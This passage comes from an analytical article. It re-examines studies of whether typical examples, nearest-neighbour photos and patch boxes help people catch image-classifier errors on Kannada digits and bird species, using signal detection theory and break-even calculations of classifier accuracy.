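4. It sorts the remaining regions into seven groups by shape, keeps the most important region in each, and removes any that largely overlap.
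5. It makes a median image of the class by taking the middle value of each pixel across all the training images.
6. It scores training images from the predicted class by how far they differ from the median image within the chosen regions, and shows the three with the lowest scores.

If N is a training image, P is the median image and Mᵢ marks one of the regions, the score is

score = Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

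where ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. Each Mᵢ is 1 inside its region and 0 elsewhere, so only differences inside the regions count. Suppose an image has three pixels, the median image is (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), and a single region covers the first two. A training image of (0.9, 0.7, 0.9) scores 0.01, and one of (0.5, 0.8, 0.1) scores 0.16. The software prefers the first, although its third pixel is far from the median.

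The input image doesn't appear in this formula. If the software scores every training image in the predicted class, as the sixth step implies, it will show the same three examples whenever the network predicts that class. But the paper also describes the method as re-ranking a set of nearest neighbours, which would make the examples vary with the input. Either way, the method depends much less on similarity to the input than ordinary nearest-neighbour selection does. In a check on 100 test images, its examples were on average farther from the input than ordinary neighbours were (6.87, against 4.92) but closer to the median image (4.14, against 5.55).

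### Did typical examples help?

Ninety-eight native English speakers judged whether 36 labels for Kannada digits were correct. Half of the labels were wrong. One group saw ordinary neighbours, chosen by the method from the earlier digit experiments, and the other saw the more typical examples.

| | Ordinary neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of wrong labels | 2.83 | 2.49 |
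| Average rating of right labels | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Incorrect judgements | 21% | 17% |
| Time spent on each label | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

The correct and incorrect judgements don't add up to 100%, presumably because some ratings were neutral. Because half the labels were wrong, the five-point gain means people with typical examples caught about ten more of every 100 wrong labels, assuming the two groups did equally well on right labels, as the ratings suggest. The boxes on bird photos increased correct rejections by more, but they also made people reject more right labels. Typical examples don't seem to have had that drawback, and people worked faster with them.

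This is good evidence that very close neighbours can make mistakes harder to spot. Both groups saw three examples from the predicted class, so the gain can't come from seeing a rival class or from seeing more examples. Typical examples probably make a misread digit look out of place.

Despite the improvement, participants found the typical examples no more helpful than the ordinary neighbours and did not trust the system more. As with the five-species bird display, the study had no group without examples, so typical examples may only have reduced the harm done by very similar ones.

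The researchers acknowledge that the method may be less effective on natural images, such as photos of birds or dogs. The Kannada digits in the dataset are centred and similar in size, so a pixel-by-pixel median still looks like a digit. The median of a hundred photos of gulls flying, swimming and standing would be a grey blur. An easier test would be to let bird experts choose three typical photos of each species and compare them with the three nearest neighbours.

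### What familiarity changes

The ability to read the script seems to matter more than which examples people see. People rated wrong labels one point higher for Kannada than for familiar digits, but replacing ordinary neighbours with typical examples lowered the ratings of wrong Kannada labels by only 0.34. The comparison is rough because the images differed, but a one-point gap would lead people to accept many labels they would otherwise reject.

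Familiarity may also determine whether people can improve on the AI. The networks in Ford and Keane's experiment read about 96% of the digits correctly in both scripts. Suppose each network labels 1,000 digits, and people accept and reject labels at the measured rates. With familiar digits, people would judge about 988 labels correctly, compared with 960 if they accepted every label. With Kannada digits, they would judge only about 881 correctly, because they would catch 17 of the 40 errors but reject 96 correct labels. People might reject fewer labels if errors were this rare, but they would have to reject far fewer to do better than the AI alone.

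Smaller differences in knowledge seem to matter less. Yang and colleagues found no clear effect of self-reported familiarity with leaves, though with 33 participants they could have missed one. In a much larger sample, *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* found no effect of mushroom knowledge on people's decisions. General knowledge of mushrooms may not be enough to tell an edible species from its poisonous lookalike. Knowing the breed didn't help in the dog experiment either.

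## Better detection of errors or more rejection overall

People who reject more of an AI's mistakes may have become better at spotting them, or they may just be rejecting more labels overall. The published rates from the bird experiments let us roughly separate the two. CHM-Corr's boxes seem to have made people stricter without making them better at telling right labels from wrong ones. Photos from five likely species made people much stricter and may also have improved their judgement a little. Being stricter helps only if the AI is wrong often enough, and it was wrong far more often in these experiments than it would be in ordinary use.

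### Judgement and caution

Signal detection theory models decisions based on uncertain evidence. For an accept-or-reject task, it assumes that the participant forms an impression of how well each label fits the bird. Right labels usually seem to fit better than wrong ones, but some wrong labels seem to fit as well as some right ones. The participant accepts every label whose apparent fit is above a threshold.

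*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses signal detection theory to model people who work with an automated aid. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance, in standard deviations, between people's average impressions of right and wrong labels. The response criterion is their threshold for rejecting a label. A display that helps people tell right labels from wrong ones raises d′, while one that only makes them more cautious moves the criterion.

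If a is the correct acceptance rate and r is the correct rejection rate, then 1 − r is the share of wrong labels that people accept, and

d′ = z(a) − z(1 − r)

c = −½ × (z(a) + z(1 − r))

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The criterion c is zero when people lean neither way, negative when they lean towards accepting and positive when they lean towards rejecting.

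In the 2022 bird experiment, people without explanations accepted 89.78% of the right labels and 58.78% of the wrong ones. These rates have z values of 1.27 and 0.22, so d′ is 1.05 and c is −0.75. With that d′, someone comparing a right label with a wrong one would find the right one more convincing about 77% of the time.

Overall accuracy may not reveal a change in the criterion, which is how much evidence people require. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people were about equally accurate with different kinds of AI support, but they required less evidence when the AI gave them a recommendation.

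### The boxes made people stricter

Nguyen and colleagues did not use signal detection, so the values below come from putting their published rates into the two formulas. The rates in the last two rows are from *PCNN*, and the others are from the 2022 experiment.

| What people saw, birds | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| Plain neighbours | 1.35 | −1.11 |
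| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 1.09 | −0.92 |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 1.04 | −0.51 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 1.17 | −0.87 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 1.17 | −0.50 |
| Five photos of the predicted species | 0.58 | −1.05 |
| One photo from each of five species | 0.82 | −0.43 |

The hidden-box groups again give the cleanest comparison from 2022. With CHM-Corr, showing the boxes left sensitivity unchanged. If people with hidden boxes had only become stricter, accepting 85.99% of the right labels as people with visible boxes did, then under the model they would have rejected 53.5% of the wrong ones. People with visible boxes rejected 53.45%. With EMD-Corr, sensitivity was slightly lower when the boxes were visible. Extra caution alone would therefore produce the 15-point rise in correct rejection that looked like the best evidence for marking patches.

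People who saw five species rejected more wrong labels than a stricter criterion alone would explain. If people who saw only the predicted species had become strict enough to accept just 79.78% of the right labels, they would have rejected about 40% of the wrong ones. People who saw five species rejected 49.31%. Of the 27-point difference between the two groups, about 18 points fit a stricter criterion and 9 fit better judgement. The 9 points are much less certain, because scores varied so much between participants that the true change in d′ could be anything from a fall of about 0.1 to a rise of about 0.6.

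Oddly, people who saw plain neighbours accepted more wrong labels than any other group in 2022, yet had the highest sensitivity, because they also accepted nearly every right label. The neighbours may not have caused this high sensitivity.

### What the confidence score could do alone

Participants in the 2022 experiment also saw a confidence score, which is useful evidence in itself. The appendix by Nguyen and colleagues gives the number of right and wrong labels with scores of at least 75%. From those counts we can work out how well a simple rule would have done on the same labels if it accepted everything at 75% or above and rejected the rest:

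| Labels and display | People's d′ | Rule's d′ | People's accuracy | Rule's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 1.05 | 1.59 | 65.5% | 75.7% |
| Plain neighbours | 1.35 | 1.90 | 64.7% | 80.6% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 1.17 | 1.88 | 69.7% | 78.4% |

The rule did better than the people in all three groups, although those people could see both the same score and the photos. The neighbour classifier's scores also separated right labels from wrong ones better than ResNet-50's did, by 0.31. People with plain neighbours had almost the same lead in sensitivity (0.30) over people without explanations, so the more informative score may account for their whole lead.

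This doesn't affect the comparison between hidden and visible boxes, because both groups saw scores from the same classifier. But it makes the rows for different classifiers weak evidence of which photos help most.

### How far to trust d′

These values come from pooled rates, and pooling people with different criteria makes them look less sensitive than they are. If two people both have a d′ of 2, but one leans towards accepting (c = −1) and the other towards rejecting (c = +1), their average rates give a d′ of only 1.28. In *PCNN*, the correct acceptance rate varied more between people who saw five species (a standard deviation of 14 points) than between people who saw one (8 points), so pooling may understate the benefit of the five-species display.

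The formulas also assume that impressions of right and wrong labels vary by the same amount. If impressions of right labels varied about 1.5 times as much, a change in the criterion alone could explain both results in *PCNN*, and CHM-Corr's boxes would have made people's judgement slightly worse. One pair of rates per display isn't enough to tell which assumption is right. Researchers could find out by asking participants how sure they were of each answer, which would show how the two rates change together as the criterion moves.

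### Why a half-wrong test rewards suspicion

The even split between right and wrong labels in the bird tests also changes which criterion is best. If the AI is right with probability p, and accepting a wrong label is K times as bad as rejecting a right one, the best criterion is

c = ln(K × (1 − p) / p) / d′

When half the labels are wrong and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best criterion is zero. Every group in the bird experiments had a criterion below zero, so a shift towards rejecting labels would have raised its score even if people got no better at detecting wrong ones. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of zero, people who saw five photos of the predicted species would have averaged 61.4% instead of 56.6% on an even split of right and wrong labels.

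In ordinary use, the same push toward rejection lowers accuracy. ResNet-50 labels 85.83% of the CUB-200 test photos correctly, so the best criterion for someone with a d′ of 1.05 is −1.72. People without explanations were already much stricter than that. At −1.72, a person would accept almost 99% of the right labels, reject only 12% of the wrong ones and score 86.4%, about half a point more than by accepting every label.

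*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with its own signal detection model. People do better by accepting more of the AI's advice when it is much more accurate than they are, and by rejecting more when it is less accurate. A neutral criterion is best only when the person and the AI are equally accurate.

### How often the AI has to be wrong

The measured rates also give people's accuracy A for any AI accuracy p, if we assume that the rates stay the same:

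A = p × a + (1 − p) × r

This is the reweighting that reversed the dog results, with a single accuracy figure in place of six kinds of photo. Two displays give the same accuracy when the first one's advantage on wrong labels exactly cancels its disadvantage on right ones. The five-species display gained 27.03 points on wrong labels and lost 11.21 on right ones, so the break-even point is

p = 27.03 / (27.03 + 11.21) = 70.7%

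It beats five photos of the predicted species only when the AI is right less than about 71% of the time. CHM-Corr with boxes beats giving no explanation only when the AI's accuracy is below about 76%, and beats showing the same neighbours without boxes only when it is below about 69%.

| What people do | AI right 50% of the time | 70% | 85% | 92.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every label | 50.0% | 70.0% | 85.0% | 92.8% |
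| Judge with no explanation | 65.5% | 75.2% | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Judge with plain neighbours | 64.7% | 77.4% | 86.8% | 91.7% |
| Judge with CHM-Corr's boxes | 69.7% | 76.2% | 81.1% | 83.6% |
| Judge with one species | 56.6% | 70.4% | 80.7% | 86.0% |
| Judge with five species | 64.5% | 70.6% | 75.2% | 77.6% |

The ranking of the methods almost reverses from left to right, as the classifier's accuracy rises. CHM-Corr's boxes are best when half the labels are wrong, but at 85% accuracy only plain neighbours improve on accepting every label, and at 92.8% no method does. The classifier in *PCNN* was right on 88.59% of the test photos. At that accuracy, people would score 76.3% with five species and 83.2% with one, so both groups would do better by accepting every label.

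The result would be different with a weak classifier, such as the ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet, which was right 62.98% of the time. At the measured rates, people who judged its labels with the five-species display would score 68.5%, compared with 65.6% for people who saw one species. They might do better still, because a weak classifier probably makes more mistakes that a novice can see.

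### Current bird classifiers

Recent classifiers are well past these break-even points. *H3Former* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.7% accuracy on CUB-200 with a network that groups related image patches into regions such as the beak or wing. *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Classification with Text as Privileged Information via Multimodal Distillation* (Venkataramanan, Ickler and Denzler, 2026) reports 92.8% for a network that classifies birds from photos alone. That network was trained to imitate another, which was trained on both photos and written descriptions of the birds and scored lower, at 91.4%.

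Both classifiers started from networks trained on ImageNet, so any overlap with CUB-200's test photos may slightly inflate their accuracy. Accuracy can be high on other datasets too. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 89.8% on iNaturalist 2021, a large collection of plant and animal photos.

About 2% of CUB-200's photos are labelled with the wrong species. These labels could account for more than a quarter of the recorded mistakes of a classifier with 92.8% accuracy, so a new accept-or-reject experiment would need corrected labels.

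Better classifiers can also give more useful confidence scores. Venkataramanan and colleagues found a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy in their network than in a standard network of the same type on all six datasets they tried. Since a simple cut-off on the score already did better than people with photos, an accurate score may help a novice more than another kind of example.

### When a missed mistake is worse

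Accuracy treats both errors as equally bad, but a birdwatcher who doubts a correct label may only have to open a field guide, while a wrong record could mislead other people for years. Suppose a classifier with 92.8% accuracy labels 1,000 birds, 928 of them correctly. At the rates measured in *PCNN*, people would respond as follows:

| | One species | Five species |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes rejected, of 72 | 16 | 36 |
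| Right labels rejected, of 928 | 84 | 188 |
| Share of accepted labels that are wrong | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| Share of rejected labels that are wrong | 16% | 16% |

The five-species display makes accepted labels slightly more likely to be right. But a rejection is no stronger a sign of an error, because about five out of six rejected labels are right in both groups. The extra rejections are worthwhile if missing a mistake is more than about 5.3 times as bad as rejecting a correct label. For a less accurate classifier, which is right 88.59% of the time, the threshold is 3.2, so the case for the display weakens as the AI improves.

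There is also an upper limit. With five species, people would still accept about 36 wrong labels along with 740 right ones. If a missed mistake is more than about 20 times as bad as a needless rejection, it is better to reject every label and ignore the AI. The display is therefore a sensible choice only when this ratio is between the two limits. Mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is far above the upper limit, so nobody should rely on a display with this correct rejection rate to decide whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

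### When mistakes are rare

All these calculations assume that people would behave the same way with an AI that is usually right. None of the bird experiments tested this by varying the share of wrong labels. The 2022 design by Nguyen and colleagues may even have taught participants to expect mistakes, because they had to judge five screening labels correctly before the main test, and two of the five were wrong.

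Indirect evidence suggests that people would adjust. In the digit experiments, people trusted the network less when it made more mistakes, so they do notice how often an AI errs. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, people miss more targets when targets are rare. Users of an accurate bird app would probably also become more willing to accept its labels, whichever photos it showed. They would then reject fewer correct labels than the table above suggests, but also catch fewer mistakes. The gap between the displays might shrink or disappear.

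A direct test would show different groups the same display but vary the share of wrong labels. This would be expensive. The 2022 experiment collected about 900 judgements of wrong bird labels per display. If only one label in ten were wrong, collecting that many would take about 9,000 judgements per display, including those of correct labels.

### Models in place of participants

Simulated participants would make such large tests much cheaper. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested whether multimodal models, which accept both text and images, can stand in for people in studies of explanations. They adapted five earlier studies and gave them to 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to see whether the models would rank kinds of explanation in the same order as people had.

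The five studies covered improving a medical prediction model, learning an artificial rule, predicting people's incomes, responding to a rejected loan application and choosing a film. None involved classifying photos. The models in the medical study received a screenshot of charts, but they did not have to recognise objects in it.

In the income task, the models used facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to decide whether that person earned more than $50,000. In one condition they also saw an AI's prediction and nearest-neighbour examples, which were the two most similar people in the AI's training data. In the original study, people were most accurate with the neighbours, less accurate with no AI and least accurate with a list of the features that mattered. Four of the 14 models reproduced that order exactly, and the rankings of all 14 correlated positively with it. With only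 three conditions, however, a random ranking would correlate positively half the time. The no-AI condition lacked both the neighbours and the prediction, so the result can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the advice.

Kenny and colleagues explain that a model whose accuracy is too high or too low in every condition should still rank the conditions correctly if its errors differ by less than the gap between the human averages. On birds, people with plain neighbours and people with no explanation differed by only 0.75 points in overall accuracy, so a small difference in the model's errors would be enough to reverse their order. Even a correct ranking by accuracy would not show the large difference in their criteria.

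Familiarity is another obstacle. The researchers also asked the models to work out someone's profession from a short biography. The models were so accurate without help that explanations had little room to improve their answers, and the researchers moved that task to an appendix. Bird photos would pose the same problem for a model that can already tell a Caspian tern from an elegant tern. Its answers could show which photos mislead novices only if it made the mistakes novices make.
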